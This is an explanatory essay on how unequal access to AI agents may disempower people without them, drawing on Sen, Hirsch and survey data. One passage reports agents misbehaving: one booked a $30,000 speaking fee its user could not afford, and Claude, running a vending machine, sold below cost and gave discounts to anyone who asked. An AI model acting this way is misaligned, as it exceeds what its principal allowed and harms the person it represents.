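# How unequal access to AI agents can disempower people who have none

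## AI agents in everyday dealings at the end of 2026

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks for someone, such as finding and booking an appointment, whereas a chatbot only answers questions. Agents reached large numbers of ordinary consumers in the autumn of 2026, and people now use them to shop, book, bargain, cancel and complain. Other people have no agent because they lack the money, skills, internet connection or trust to use one, or because they prefer to do without. They still want the same appointments and deal with the same shops and public offices as people with agents, and researchers have begun to ask what they could lose.

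Suppose two people in the same town need a skin specialist, and the clinic's booking page shows nothing free for two months. One checks the page every morning and again before bed. The other has told an agent to take any slot this month, and the agent reloads the page day and night. When another patient cancels one afternoon, the agent books the slot within a minute or so, and the first person sees nothing free when she checks that night. She is no less skilled or patient than she was a year earlier, when checking twice a day might have been enough.

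In October 2026, a New York Times columnist tried to book a table at a twelve-seat restaurant in Oakland, California, first by hand and then with two AI agents. Someone else took every table the moment it appeared, according to the column, which also ran in The Indian Express as *Put your AI agents to work with these 5 killer tasks*. Both agents failed repeatedly before one reached the confirmation screen for a table in late November.

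### What an agent does when someone gives it an errand

The two agents in that trial were Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel* (2026) said that agents had "yet to catch on widely", though they already had a following among programmers. Muse is free for most uses. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has said the company plans to pay for Muse by taking a cut of transactions. OpenAI released Dots on 29 September, for paying customers only, at $100 a month for an individual. Anthropic was testing an agent called Duet in October.

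All of these differ from a bot, an older or simpler program that repeats one fixed online action, such as refreshing a booking page and buying. Somebody has to program a bot for each site, and an unexpected pop-up message can stop it. An agent takes instructions in plain English and works from what is on the screen. Kiplinger's *The New AI Agents Will Tackle Your To-Do List* (May 2025) relays Microsoft's explanation of how this works. The software captures an image of the screen, and a language model (the kind of AI that also runs chatbots) works out what the buttons and forms are for. The software then clicks, types or scrolls with a virtual mouse and keyboard, and repeats these steps until it has finished. So a person who can't program a bot can get much of what a bot does by typing a sentence.

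Based on the description in Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), a booking with Muse works roughly as follows. The user states the goal, and Muse opens a browser on its own computer in Meta's cloud. A separate program must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse keeps working after the user closes the app and can fill in the form when something changes. It asks the user for permission before sending an email or spending money.

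A user who is asleep when that request for permission arrives may lose the slot. The columnist dealt with this by telling both agents beforehand that they could book any table that came up. OpenAI lets users of Dots set rules for what the agent may do alone, although some actions, such as changing a password, are always left to the user, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Unveils Always-On 'Dots' Agents, Cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol Model At DevDay 2026* (2026).

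Buying works the same way but with a longer wait in the middle, since an agent can watch a price for weeks and alert the user only when it falls below a set figure. Muse can then pay with a single-use card number that hides the real one. Agents can also do some haggling. The columnist needed tyres and asked both agents to find the lowest price online and get a nearby shop to match it. They found a set for $80 less than the shop's price and filled in a form on the shop's website, and the shop agreed by email while the columnist was out.

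AI agents help with returns mostly by handling the ones people would otherwise give up on. Megan Roszak, a business owner in San Francisco, told CBS News that she used to give up on returning online purchases because it was annoying (*How people are using AI agents to handle annoying tasks*). She gave the returns to an agent called Fo and got $250 back.

Disputing a bill takes more exchanges. The fullest example comes from NEPM's *AI agents can save you money* (2026), a public-radio report of 4 December. Bob Lindsey, a retired technology worker in Houston, had let the AI agent Muse into his inbox to clear out old messages. Muse picked out a receipt for a pair of dress shirts at about $70 and a later advertisement from the same shop with the same shirts on sale. Lindsey asked the shop to match the lower price, and the shop refused. Muse then drafted a request for a one-time courtesy exception,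 Lindsey sent it, and he got $54.11. Later he had Muse telephone two companies. It cancelled one subscription and negotiated a lower price for another, saving him about $500 a year. Muse supplied attention and persistence more than expertise. Lindsey could have done all of this himself, but he told NEPM that he "never would have thought of it" in the case of the shirts.

### Availability, quality and quantity

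People's access to AI agents can differ in more than whether they have one. *Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2026; current version dated 28 August 2026) provides the fullest framework so far. It defines agentic inequality as differences in power and outcomes that may arise from unequal access to agents, and divides access into availability, quality and quantity.

Availability is whether a person can use even one agent. An agent may not be offered where they live. Meta launched Muse only in the United States, for example, so a person in Portugal could not get it. Cost, language or a lack of digital skill can also keep a person from using an agent that is offered. The columnist's former nanny, who is uncomfortable with technology, was able to use Muse to look for a new family to work for because a former employer set it up for her. Muse answered eight job advertisements at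 once, and two families replied within the hour. Sharp and colleagues add that some people could use an agent but choose not to, for ethical or practical reasons, so a gap in use is not always due to a barrier.

One point in their paper was out of date within two weeks. They wrote in August that capable agents were still difficult to use because the surrounding software was new, complex and controlled by a few providers. Eleven days later, Meta released a free AI agent that it says needs no technical experience.

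Quality covers how well the agent reasons, how fast and reliably it works, which outside systems it can operate, and how it tends to behave, such as how hard it pushes in a negotiation. Sharp and colleagues expect reasoning and the ability to operate outside systems to matter most for inequality. An agent can be better in some of these ways and worse in others. In the columnist's two-week trial, Dots, at $100 a month, was the agent that got the restaurant table. But it stalled on the nanny's job advertisements because its browser kept failing, and the columnist judged the free agent better for everyday chores. OpenAI's Alexander Embiricos answered that the company had designed Dots for harder work, such as helping a freelancer run a business, and expected to make it free eventually. One person's errands are weak evidence, but they count against the assumption that a more expensive agent is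 always better.

People can already pay extra for speed. According to *OpenAI DevDay 2026* (Shivam, 2026), OpenAI's new $500 monthly plan includes the fastest access to GPT-6 Astra, the model that also powers Dots. Whether a faster model wins more appointments is unknown, and speed would matter only where seconds decide who gets one.

A poor agent can also leave its user worse off than having no agent. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* reported in April 2026 that a San Francisco entrepreneur asked an agent to find him a speaking opportunity at Davos, and it secured one for a $30,000 fee he could not afford. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine in 2025, and Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. With newer models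 and better oversight, the business improved in Anthropic's own offices, but the same system lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal and gave away a games console. Agents have improved since, but one that gives in to anyone who asks represents its owner poorly, and the owner may not find out until they are billed.

Quantity is the number of agents that one person can run. Carrol Chang, a chief executive and mother of three in New York, built several for her household. One works out travel times to her children's sports fixtures and puts them in the calendar, another reads the school's emails, and another plans meals. She estimates that her weekly household administration fell from between five and eight hours to about two, according to Hindustan Times' *New York CEO says AI agents cut her weekly household admin time*. Chang's agents take nothing from anybody else, but a patient with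 ten agents watching ten clinics could take appointments from patients who have none. According to research that Sharp and colleagues review, running more agents can improve results on complex tasks, with larger gains on the harder ones, but near-identical agents increasingly duplicate each other's work.

### Why an agent might differ from a better tool

Every useful technology reaches some people before others, as the telephone and the home computer did. Sharp and colleagues give two reasons to think that unequal access to AI agents differs from these earlier cases.

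One way AI agents differ from other tools is that a person can delegate many tasks to them at once. A fast internet connection helps someone fill in a form sooner, but she still fills in one form at a time, so the hours in her day limit what she can do. Someone with many agents is more like an employer with staff, limited instead by what the provider allows or what she can pay for.

Agents can also compete directly with each other. When both sides of a deal have one, or when several people want the same thing, the agents may bid, plan and negotiate for their users faster than any person can follow. The outcome then depends less on people's own choices and behavior and more on whose agent is better.

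Neither running many programs at once nor having programs compete is wholly new. Ticket touts have long run many bots at once, and trading programs have long competed on stock exchanges. Agents are more general, since the same software can book the dentist and dispute the phone bill without anyone writing a new program. There is also more evidence at present for the argument from delegation than for the argument from competition. Roszak, Lindsey and Chang all delegated, but none of their stories involves a rival agent.

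Delegation can also help people whom earlier technologies left behind. Sharp and colleagues point out that agents which fill in forms and chase up entitlements could reduce the paperwork that falls hardest on people with low incomes. Overall, they expect broad access to basic agents, with inequality persisting in the most valuable uses. The free Muse and the $100 Dots loosely fit that expectation, except that Muse did better at errands.

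### How many people use agents

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada, or roughly one in forty inhabitants, created a Muse agent in its first month and a half, according to Meta figures that NEPM reported. The figure counts everyone who created an agent, including people who tried Muse once and then forgot about it.

Far more people use chatbots than agents. OpenAI claims 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, but this figure shows little about agents except that a great many people are one step away from having one. The surveys that reporters cite do not measure agent use either. Roughly a quarter of Americans aged 18 to 39 told the research firm Statista in November 2025 that they had tried AI for shopping or researching products, which could mean only that they had asked a chatbot about headphones. Other surveys cover attitudes. NEPM reported that shoppers are growing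 more comfortable with agents, but that their trust drops sharply at the checkout, where most would rather complete the purchase themselves. The evidence on agent use therefore comes mainly from companies, and their figures conflict.

In November 2026 Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb all indicated that hardly anyone was reaching them through an agent. TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off*, which took the companies' statements from the news site TechSpot, described a small handful of agent transactions in recent weeks. Uber compared this with 320 million bookings by people in the week of Halloween. TechRadar called these car rides, but the figure must include deliveries, since Uber (2026) reported 4,061 million trips of all kinds in the third quarter, or about 310 million a week. A handful is a negligible share of Uber's bookings with or without deliveries.

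There can be ten million agents and still only a handful of agent bookings. People who have an agent compare options but then pay by hand leave no agent transaction. Some agents may also go uncounted, because software that clicks through an ordinary website can look much like a customer. People also gain little by delegating a ride, since ordering one takes a few taps and another car usually comes if someone else gets the first.

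A small number of agents can matter much more when places are scarce. Suppose a clinic opens 20 appointments, 1,000 people want one, and 25 of those people have agents. If the agents always get there first, they take all 20 appointments, and the 975 people searching by hand get none. If the clinic had opened 1,000 appointments, the agents would have taken 25 and everyone else would still have had a place. In general, if N people want S places and a share p of them have agents that always win, agent users take pN places, or all S once pN reaches S. The share of people with agents needed to take every place is therefore S/N, which falls as the shortage worsens.

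The assumption that agents always win is the extreme case, and the columnist's agents lost repeatedly before one got through. However, p is probably higher than average where places are scarce, because people have most reason to try an agent when searching by hand keeps failing. The Uber and DoorDash counts are not evidence for or against this. Airbnb's count is weak evidence against it, since only one party can have a particular house on a particular weekend and Airbnb also found almost no agents among its customers. But a traveller who misses one house can usually find a similar one, whereas a patient who misses the only available appointment of the month has no such substitute.

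## What relative disempowerment means

Relative disempowerment happens when a person can obtain or influence less because other people have gained power, rather than because the person has lost any abilities. The woman who checked the clinic's page twice a day was disempowered in this way.

Let V(m, M) be what a person can obtain when her own means (money, skill, time, tools) are m and everybody else's are M. When other people get agents, M rises to M′. She suffers relative disempowerment if V(m, M′) is lower than V(m, M), meaning that she can obtain less than before even though her own means have not changed. Agentic inequality is instead a difference between people, and it can grow even if nobody obtains less than before.

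Relative disempowerment compares what a person without an agent obtains with what she would have obtained if other people had no agents either. That baseline may differ from what she obtained last year. Suppose a clinic hires another doctor in the same month that other patients start using agents. A patient without one may then get an appointment sooner than last year, but later than she would have if the others had no agents. Comparing her wait before and after the agents arrived would miss this loss.

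### Losses that are easy to confuse with it

A person whose eyesight fails, whose phone breaks, or whose clinic runs out of money and closes can obtain less than before, even if nobody else has an agent. These are absolute losses, and people with agents suffer them too.

Relative disempowerment also differs from income inequality. A person's income, and the gap between it and her neighbours', can stay the same while other people's AI agents book the appointments she used to get. Conversely, a wide income gap may not deprive her of anything she needs. The economist Amartya Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, calls it absurd to describe a man as poor because he can buy only one Cadillac a day when others in his community can buy two.

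Relative disempowerment doesn't require envy. The woman at the clinic may not know that agents exist, and her chance of an appointment doesn't depend on whether she resents anyone. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift make the same point about goods such as education, where a person's prospects depend on how much others have. *Priority and Position* (Freiman 2014), which disputes much of their argument, quotes them as saying that the case for evening out such goods has "nothing to do with envy".

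People who have an agent risk becoming dependent on it. Sharp and colleagues expect people with few other resources to rely on their agents most, which would expose them most to poor quality and interruptions in service. The same person can be harmed first by having no agent and then by depending on one, if she gets an agent because she keeps losing appointments and then cannot manage without it.

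### Positional goods

A positional good, such as a place in a queue, is one whose absolute value to its holder depends on how much of it they have compared with others. Most philosophers now use this definition, which comes from Brighouse and Swift. The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but never defined it clearly. Tyssedal (2025) argues in *What is a positional good?* that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply can't be increased much, at least in the short or medium term, without lowering their quality. Hirsch's examples include Old Master paintings, suburban land and leadership jobs.

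The clinic's appointments fit Hirsch's idea because there are only so many this month. The agent fits Brighouse and Swift's because its value for booking an appointment depends on how many other patients have an agent. Tyssedal regards the fixed supply as more basic, because it explains why people's rank in something else, such as education or money, comes to matter so much.

Take again the clinic with 20 appointments, 1,000 patients and agents that always win, and let luck decide among people with the same means.

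| Patients with an agent | Chance with an agent | Chance without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 2% |
| 1 | 100% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 100% | 0% |
| 500 | 4% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 2% | – |

The first patient to get an agent greatly improves their own chance and barely reduces anyone else's. Once twenty have one, the rest have no chance, and any further agent users gain only by reducing the chances of earlier ones. When all thousand have an agent, each has a 2% chance again. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of Hirsch's book, compares this kind of competition to a circus crowd in which one man stands on tiptoe to see better and soon everyone does. Anyone who can't stand on tiptoe then sees less than before.

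Tyssedal finds three processes in Hirsch's book that can follow when too many people want a good in fixed supply. The good may become crowded, it may go to whoever pays most, or people may have to meet more requirements to get it, as when employers start asking for a degree for a job that school-leavers used to do. Agents could cause any of these. Thousands of agents reloading a booking page might slow it down for everyone, patients might pay for faster agents, and a clinic might add identity checks to keep agents out, which people searching by hand would also have to pass. Hirsch thought that such competition tends to waste effort, as in the last row of the table, where a thousand people run agents and get the same odds they had without them.

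### How falling behind becomes an absolute loss

Sen's lecture was about whether poverty in rich countries means having less than other people or less than some absolute minimum. He separates "achieving relatively less than others" from "achieving absolutely less because of falling behind others". He illustrates the second with an example that draws on Hirsch. A person who wants a quiet beach has no wish to outdo anyone, but she can enjoy one only while she knows about it and most other people don't.

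Sen distinguishes commodities from capabilities. A bicycle is a commodity, and being able to get around on it is a capability, which a disabled person may lack even if she owns the bicycle. Sen thinks that a person's standard of living consists of capabilities, and that the commodities needed for the same capability can change. His best-known example comes from Adam Smith, who wrote that the Greeks and Romans lived comfortably without linen, but that a respectable day labourer in the Europe of Smith's own day would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt. Whether the labourer avoids shame doesn't depend on how ashamed others are, but what he has to own to avoid it depends on what they wear. Sen concludes that poverty is absolute when measured in capabilities, but very often relative when measured in commodities.

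Cass (2023), in *Positional Goods and Social Equality*, suggests that a smartphone, or at least internet access, is now a necessity like the linen shirt, as are a credit card and an address. AI agents have not reached that point, and perhaps never will. For the woman at the clinic, the capability is seeing a skin specialist within a reasonable time. Having a phone and some patience has been enough for that, and the worry is that it won't be in the future.

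Sen adds that people differ in how many resources they need to have the same capability. An older or disabled person may need considerably more to move around or take part in community life. So if everyone got the same AI agent for free, they would not all be able to do the same things with it.

### Displacement, a rising standard and withdrawal

Other people's agents can reduce what a person can obtain by at least three routes.

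In displacement, the rules stay the same but rivals get faster, as in the beach and clinic examples. It happens only where something is scarce, but a few agent users can be enough to cause it, and no institution has to decide anything. At the clinic, more appointments would ease it, and so might a rule other than first come, first served.

When a standard rises, what used to be adequate no longer is, as with the linen shirt. Sen gives another example from an unpublished paper by Theo Cooper. A child in Western Europe or North America might be unable to follow the school programme without a television at home, whereas a child in Tanzania could do without one. Both children have the same need for education, but the European or North American child requires more things to meet it. Agents might have a similar effect on renting a flat. A landlord who once answered any polite enquiry may come to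 expect references, payslips and a covering letter within the hour, because most applicants' agents now send them. He may then stop answering two-line enquiries, even if they are as polite as before. Scarcity makes this more likely but isn't necessary, since an official with enough money to pay every valid claim might still come to distrust the short ones.

Withdrawal means that the old way of getting something is no longer available. Sen observes that where most families own cars, public transport may be poor, and a family without a car can then be absolutely poor when it might not have been in a poorer society. The family loses the bus because its neighbours stopped taking it, not because they competed with it for seats. Similarly, when most households own refrigerators, shops can change how they sell food, which makes living without one harder. Sharp and colleagues see a comparable risk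 if governments start to design public services around agents. Withdrawal usually takes many agent users and a decision by an institution, and it can cut people off from things that are not scarce. It may also be slow to reverse, since a company that has closed its call centre has to hire and train people before it can answer the phone again.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a neighbour's agent finds a half-price sofa that had gone unsold for weeks because nobody else wanted it. The neighbour is better off and the gap between them and everyone else is a little wider, but nobody has been disempowered. Although other people have one fewer sofa to buy, if that counted as relative disempowerment, every purchase would disempower the whole town. In Sen's terms, they have lost a commodity they did not want but no capability, because they can still furnish their homes as well as before.

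A second person refuses to use agents on principle and keeps missing out on appointments. She does suffer relative disempowerment, because other people's added power causes her loss, whatever her reasons for refusing. Whether anybody owes her a remedy is a separate question. The philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Equality or Priority?*, remarks that most egalitarians are not concerned about inequalities that result from people's own choices. But her refusal did her no harm until other people began using agents, and she did not choose that change.

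Suppose everyone gains but one group gains less. Shops cut prices because agents compare them so thoroughly, and this saves people with agents $300 a year and people without agents $100. That is agentic inequality without relative disempowerment. It could become relative disempowerment later if both groups bid for something in fixed supply, such as flats. An extra $200 a year is unlikely to decide who gets a flat, but a much larger difference might.

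Even a rich woman with a personal assistant can suffer relative disempowerment if she has no agent. For years her assistant got her a table at any restaurant she liked. Now thousands of people with free agents want the same tables, and the assistant, who books by hand, is too late. The woman can obtain less because other people have gained power. Few people would feel sorry for her, since she can get an agent tomorrow and has lost only an advantage over people who couldn't afford an assistant.

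Relative disempowerment is therefore not always unjust. Anyone who objects to it has to point to other facts, above all who loses, how badly off they already were and what they lose.

### The argument in four premises

Someone who thinks that agents will harm disadvantaged people could argue as follows:

1. Agents give their users an edge in contests for scarce things and in claims against companies and public offices.
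2. People without agents are mostly people who were already at a disadvantage.
3. Institutions adapt to agent users, which means that they change their rules, prices, staffing or channels because many of their users now have agents.
4. These adaptations lower what people without agents can obtain, and nothing compensates them.

If all four premises hold, agents leave many people who were already badly off with less than they would otherwise have had. But if each premise has a 70% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is only about 24%. The conclusion might still be true even if one of the premises is false, because displacement can happen without any adaptation.

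To test whether agents give people an advantage, researchers could give them to half of a group of volunteers and have the other half search by hand for the same appointments. If both halves did equally well, that would refute the claim. This might happen if websites block agents. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, report that Amazon, WhatsApp and the New York Times restrict automated access in their terms of service, and that the internet company Cloudflare offers a free tool that blocks agents. They also report that people soon find ways around each new defence. The advantage may therefore well exist on some websites and not on others, and it may disappear and return over time.

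The claim that poor, older and disabled people are more likely to lack capable agents would be false if they used them as often as everyone else and for the same tasks. Sharp and colleagues suggest counting agents by income and region, and testing free agents against paid ones on a standard set of tasks. They also note that ChatGPT, which people can use in plain language, spread much faster in low- and middle-income countries than earlier, more technical AI tools. That is some evidence against the claim, although a chatbot is not an agent. If the claim is false, people without agents could still lose out, but they would not mainly be those who had least to begin with.

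The premise that institutions adapt to agents would be wrong if agents became common and clinics, shops and public offices still kept the same rules, prices and phone lines for years. A closed phone line would not confirm the premise, because companies also close phone lines to save money. Researchers would have to link the change to agents, for instance by comparing branches that have many agent users with branches that have few. So few agents use Uber, DoorDash and Airbnb that these companies have little reason yet to change anything because of them.

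The last premise is the most likely to vary from place to place. If agents flood a clinic's booking page, the clinic might start drawing lots among everyone who applied that day, and people without agents would then do better than they did before the lottery. Or patients with agents might stop telephoning while the clinic keeps all its receptionists, so that callers get through sooner. Evidence that such gains commonly offset the losses of people without agents would refute the premise. Deciding what counts as compensation would still take judgment, since cheaper shoes do not obviously make up for a missed skin examination.

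### Would it help to take agents away?

One objection to complaints about inequality, which Parfit calls the Levelling Down Objection, is that they seem to recommend making some people worse off for nobody's benefit. If inequality is bad in itself, then removing it must be in one way an improvement, however it is done. Blinding sighted people would then be in one way better, even if it did nothing for the blind. Many people find that impossible to believe. By the same reasoning, deleting every AI agent in the country would be in one way good, even if nobody gained anything from it.

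Some egalitarians accept the implication but deny that it counts against their view. Gustafsson's *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality* quotes the philosopher Larry Temkin, who agrees that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where all are. Temkin does not want to blind anybody, because "Equality is not all that matters." But a person can object to relative disempowerment because of its bad effects, such as the woman's missed appointment, without accepting Temkin's view. Parfit distinguishes the belief that inequality has bad effects from the belief that it is bad in itself, and his objection applies only to the second.

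Brighouse and Swift argue that taking some of a positional good from the people who have most makes the others better off in absolute terms, so even someone who cares only about the worst off has a reason to do it. Freiman notes that this is not levelling down in the usual sense, since somebody benefits. For example, if luck rather than agents decided who got the clinic's 20 appointments, the 975 patients who lost out to the 25 agent users would each have a 2% chance, and on average 19.5 of the appointments would go to them.

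Tyssedal thinks that Brighouse and Swift are wrong about positional goods in general. He imagines ten people and three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If the differences in education narrow but the order stays the same, the same three people get the jobs. If everyone has the same education, there are still only three jobs, so employers would choose in some other way, and nobody can know in advance whether the people who lost before would do any better.

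Much of this applies to agents too. A rule that slowed every agent from one second to ten wouldn't help a woman who looks at the page at night. A ban might give the appointments to whoever can sit at a computer all day, which many people's jobs don't allow. But Tyssedal also considers the possibility of doing better under a new method too slight to count as a benefit. That seems too strict for the clinic, because it can choose the new method itself. If it draws lots, 975 people go from no chance to a small one.

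Brighouse and Swift's reply also applies only to contests. When Bob Lindsey's agent helped him get a refund on his shirts, the money did not come from another customer. Taking his agent away would have denied him the refund without benefiting any other shopper, which is the kind of levelling down Parfit had in mind. Since the same agent can both claim refunds and compete for appointments, a general ban on agents would prevent harmless gains as well as harmful ones.

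Cass and Freiman discuss other ways to help people who lose such contests. Cass considers changing the contest so that rank matters less, for example by requiring employers to ignore qualifications beyond those the job needs. A clinic that allocates appointments by lot does something similar, and its patients can still use their agents for other errands. Freiman prefers to increase the supply of whatever people are competing for. He warns that levelling down can defeat its own purpose. For example, holding back education might open five jobs to less educated people but prevent the creation of six others. More appointments would help everyone at the clinic, but the clinic can't find another skin specialist by next week.

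### Inequalities that agents may reduce

Rich people had help long before AI agents existed. Sharp and colleagues observe that societies already tolerate large differences in access to legal and financial advice, and they ask whether differences in agents should have to meet a stricter standard. Pattison and colleagues are more hopeful, arguing that agents could give ordinary people the help that mainly wealthy people now get from lawyers, consultants, brokers and personal assistants. An agent could challenge an unfair charge or negotiate better terms for someone who would never hire a lawyer over $50. From this point of view, the woman at the clinic was never competing on equal terms, because some patients already had an assistant to book for them. Keeping agents away from everyone would preserve that advantage, while a free agent may be the first help of this kind that she can afford.

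This objection may well be right about claims. If a free agent gets someone a refund she was already entitled to, she catches up with people who could have paid somebody to pursue one, and usually no other customer loses anything.

In a contest, help that few people can afford displaces few people. In the table above, one patient with an unbeatable helper lowers everyone else's chance from 2% to 1.9%, while twenty patients with free agents lower it to zero. Personal assistants are expensive, so few people have them. As agents get cheaper, more people catch up with the rich, but those who still have no agent lose more than they ever lost to other people's personal assistants.

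Whether agents reduce the old inequalities or add to them therefore depends a good deal on who gets one. If people who could never afford a human assistant are among the first to use free agents well, the gap between them and the rich should shrink. If they are the last, they will have to compete with other people's agents as well as with rich people's staff.

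## Who goes without a capable agent

Older people and people with low incomes use AI less than others do, which gives some support to the premise that people without agents were mostly already at a disadvantage. The support is indirect because the large surveys of 2025 and 2026 covered chatbots and other AI tools, and all took place before Meta released its free agent in September 2026. The surveys also found many non-users who are neither old nor poor.

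Counting users measures only part of the digital divide. Early research mostly counted who had a computer and a connection. Later researchers commonly speak of three levels of the divide: unequal access to digital technology, unequal skill in using it and unequal benefit from using it. Sharp and colleagues, citing Jan van Dijk, a Dutch scholar of communication, and others, note that people can have formal access to a technology without being able to use it effectively.

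Access to an AI agent means having a device, an internet connection and an agent one can afford. Skill means being able to tell the agent what one wants, give it the right permissions and notice its mistakes. Benefit is what the person gets from using the agent, such as a refund or an earlier appointment. A man who sets up Muse, refuses to connect it to his email and never opens it again has access but no benefit.

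### Age, income and education

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. When asked whether they ever use an AI chatbot like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, 49% said yes. The share was 66% among adults under 30, 61% among those aged 30 to 49, 42% among those aged 50 to 64, and 23% among those aged 65 and over. By income, it ranged from 41% in the lower tier (below about $51,900 a year for a household of three) to 66% in the upper tier (above about $155,600). The gap between the youngest and oldest groups was 43 percentage points, compared with 25 between the lower and upper income tiers. Black and Hispanic adults, at 49% each, used chatbots about as much as White adults, at 46%.

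These rates don't directly test the premise that people without agents are mostly older or low-income. People aged 65 and over are a little under a quarter of American adults, so on these figures they make up only about a third of those who don't use chatbots. Adding younger people with low incomes might bring the share past half, but the published tables don't show how far the two groups overlap. A third of upper-income adults don't use chatbots either. The premise seems right as a tendency, but "mostly" may be too strong.

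In Britain, AI use falls even more steeply in old age. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people aged 16 and over between November 2025 and March 2026, and sent paper questionnaires to some of the households least likely to answer online. Overall, 59% had used generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) in the previous three months, but only 8% of those aged 85 or over had. Use also varied by region, from 69% in London to 51% in North East England. Ofcom, the communications regulator, surveyed 7,533 adults in autumn 2025. Its *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026) reports that 54% used AI tools such as ChatGPT, rising to 79% among people aged 16 to 24. The two totals differ at least partly because the survey questions were different.

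DSIT's clearest figures on disability cover digital skills in general. In them, 59% of adults with a disability said they could complete most digital tasks without difficulty, compared with 82% of other adults. Disabled people are older on average, so age probably explains some of that gap.

The evidence on education is mixed. The marketing firm Digital Applied (2026) cites a 2025 Brookings analysis that found 57% of Americans had used generative AI for personal purposes, compared with 67% of those with at least a bachelor's degree. If somewhat more than a third of adults have a degree, about half of those without one must have used it. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the familiar pattern of graduates adopting new technology first.

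*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that AI-assisted writing was somewhat more common in less educated areas. The study examined 687,241 complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US agency that deals with banks and lenders. Its method estimates how much of a large body of text AI has written or heavily edited, without trying to judge each complaint. The estimated share was about 1.5% before ChatGPT came out, which is the method's false-alarm rate, and 17.7% by August 2024. Liang and colleagues then divided areas by whether the proportion of residents with a bachelor's degree was above or below their state's median. In the third quarter of 2024, the share was 19.9% in the less educated areas and 17.4% in the more educated ones. The gap was a little larger within highly urban areas, at 21.4%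 against 17.8%, so it doesn't simply reflect differences between urban and rural areas. Overall, the share was higher in highly urban areas (18.2%) than elsewhere (10.9%), which is the more familiar pattern.

The difference of two and a half percentage points is small, and it compares areas rather than individuals, so graduates might be the ones using AI in the less educated areas. The figures also cover only people who complained, and the text can't show whether another person helped them write it. Still, graduates could use AI more in general while people with less schooling use it more for formal letters, where they need it most. If so, AI use partly follows need, which counts against the premise for claims made to companies and public offices. Liang and colleagues call for further study of whether AI help led to better results.

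### What money buys

Meta's agent Muse has been free for most uses in the US since September 2026, so price alone need not keep an American from having an agent. Users can message it through WhatsApp, according to Lubnina's column for the Russian news outlet Kommersant, *Воспользоваться ИИ-агентами смогут не все* ("Not everyone will be able to use AI agents"). An ordinary smartphone may therefore be enough. Devices are common in rich countries. In the UK, where Meta did not launch Muse, DSIT found that 96% of adults had a smartphone, tablet, laptop or desktop computer for their own use.

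OpenAI's agent, Dots, starts at $100 a month. A year at that price takes 2.3% of income for a household at the top of Pew's lower-income tier and under 1% for one at the bottom of the upper-income tier. OpenAI's $500-a-month plan would take nearly 12% of the first household's income and about 4% of the second's.

How much a more expensive agent helps depends on the task. Lubnina reports that Dots connects to about 4,000 applications and can, for example, follow a company's internal messages and prepare changes to its projects. Those features are of little use to someone who just needs to find a dentist. Sharp and colleagues expect paid tiers to offer stronger reasoning, faster responses and more tools, but think a "good-enough" tier may cover most everyday uses once further improvements stop making much difference. The newspaper columnist had a similar experience, preferring the free agent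 for chores.

In programming, cheap access to AI agents already has clear limits. LeadDev's *Your interview questions assume candidates can afford Claude Code Max* (2026) reports that GitHub removed the premium models from the student plan of Copilot, its programming assistant, in March 2026, and capped the plan at 200 credits a month in June. One user complained that a single prompt had used up the month's allowance. James Lowman, who leads a team of engineers at Starboard, used to ask job candidates about the last three "skills" they had written for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A student applying for an internship said they had written none because they could afford only free tools. James Rowe, an engineering manager who was between jobs, was spending $100 a month on such tools, and all his interviewers expected him to be good with them.

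Programmers are an unusual group, and their agents do long jobs that cost providers a lot to run. Their experience suggests that unequal quality will matter in paid work before it matters for tasks like booking a doctor's appointment. Matthew Sharp, the lead author of *Agentic Inequality*, told LeadDev that expertise and time are barriers as well as money. A single parent with a full-time job may be able to afford the subscription but have no free evenings to practise using it.

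### Saying what one wants, and checking the result

The best argument that agents will narrow the digital divide is that using one takes a skill most people already have. DSIT found that 96% of British internet users had sent or received messages through apps such as WhatsApp without help in the previous three months, but only 66% had booked travel or a holiday online without help. Some of the rest didn't travel, but others presumably found the booking sites too difficult. Those people could book by messaging an agent that fills in the forms for them. Such an agent might help most when a person's disability makes a mouse or a small screen hard to use.

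Sharp and colleagues think that people may at first need a high level of digital literacy to set complex goals and manage an agent through several steps, but that this should matter less as the software improves. People also differ in how well they instruct an agent, which may matter more in a negotiation than in a simple booking.

Plain language helps less with permissions. To act for someone on a website, an agent often has to log in as that person. DSIT found that 13% of British users of online government services had run into trouble because they couldn't remember a username or password. Dots leaves changing a password to its user, so it would get stuck there too. Granting an agent too few permissions keeps it waiting for its user, while granting too many may lead to an unexpected bill.

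Catching an agent's mistakes takes judgment, which doesn't come automatically with youth or practice. Ofcom asked social media users to assess a fake profile. The youngest group, aged 16 to 24, did best, with 88% spotting the fake. People aged 25 to 44 were the most likely to be taken in, although they are very active online. Noticing that an agent has booked the wrong clinic is a different task, but the result suggests that the people who use agents most won't always be the best at checking them.

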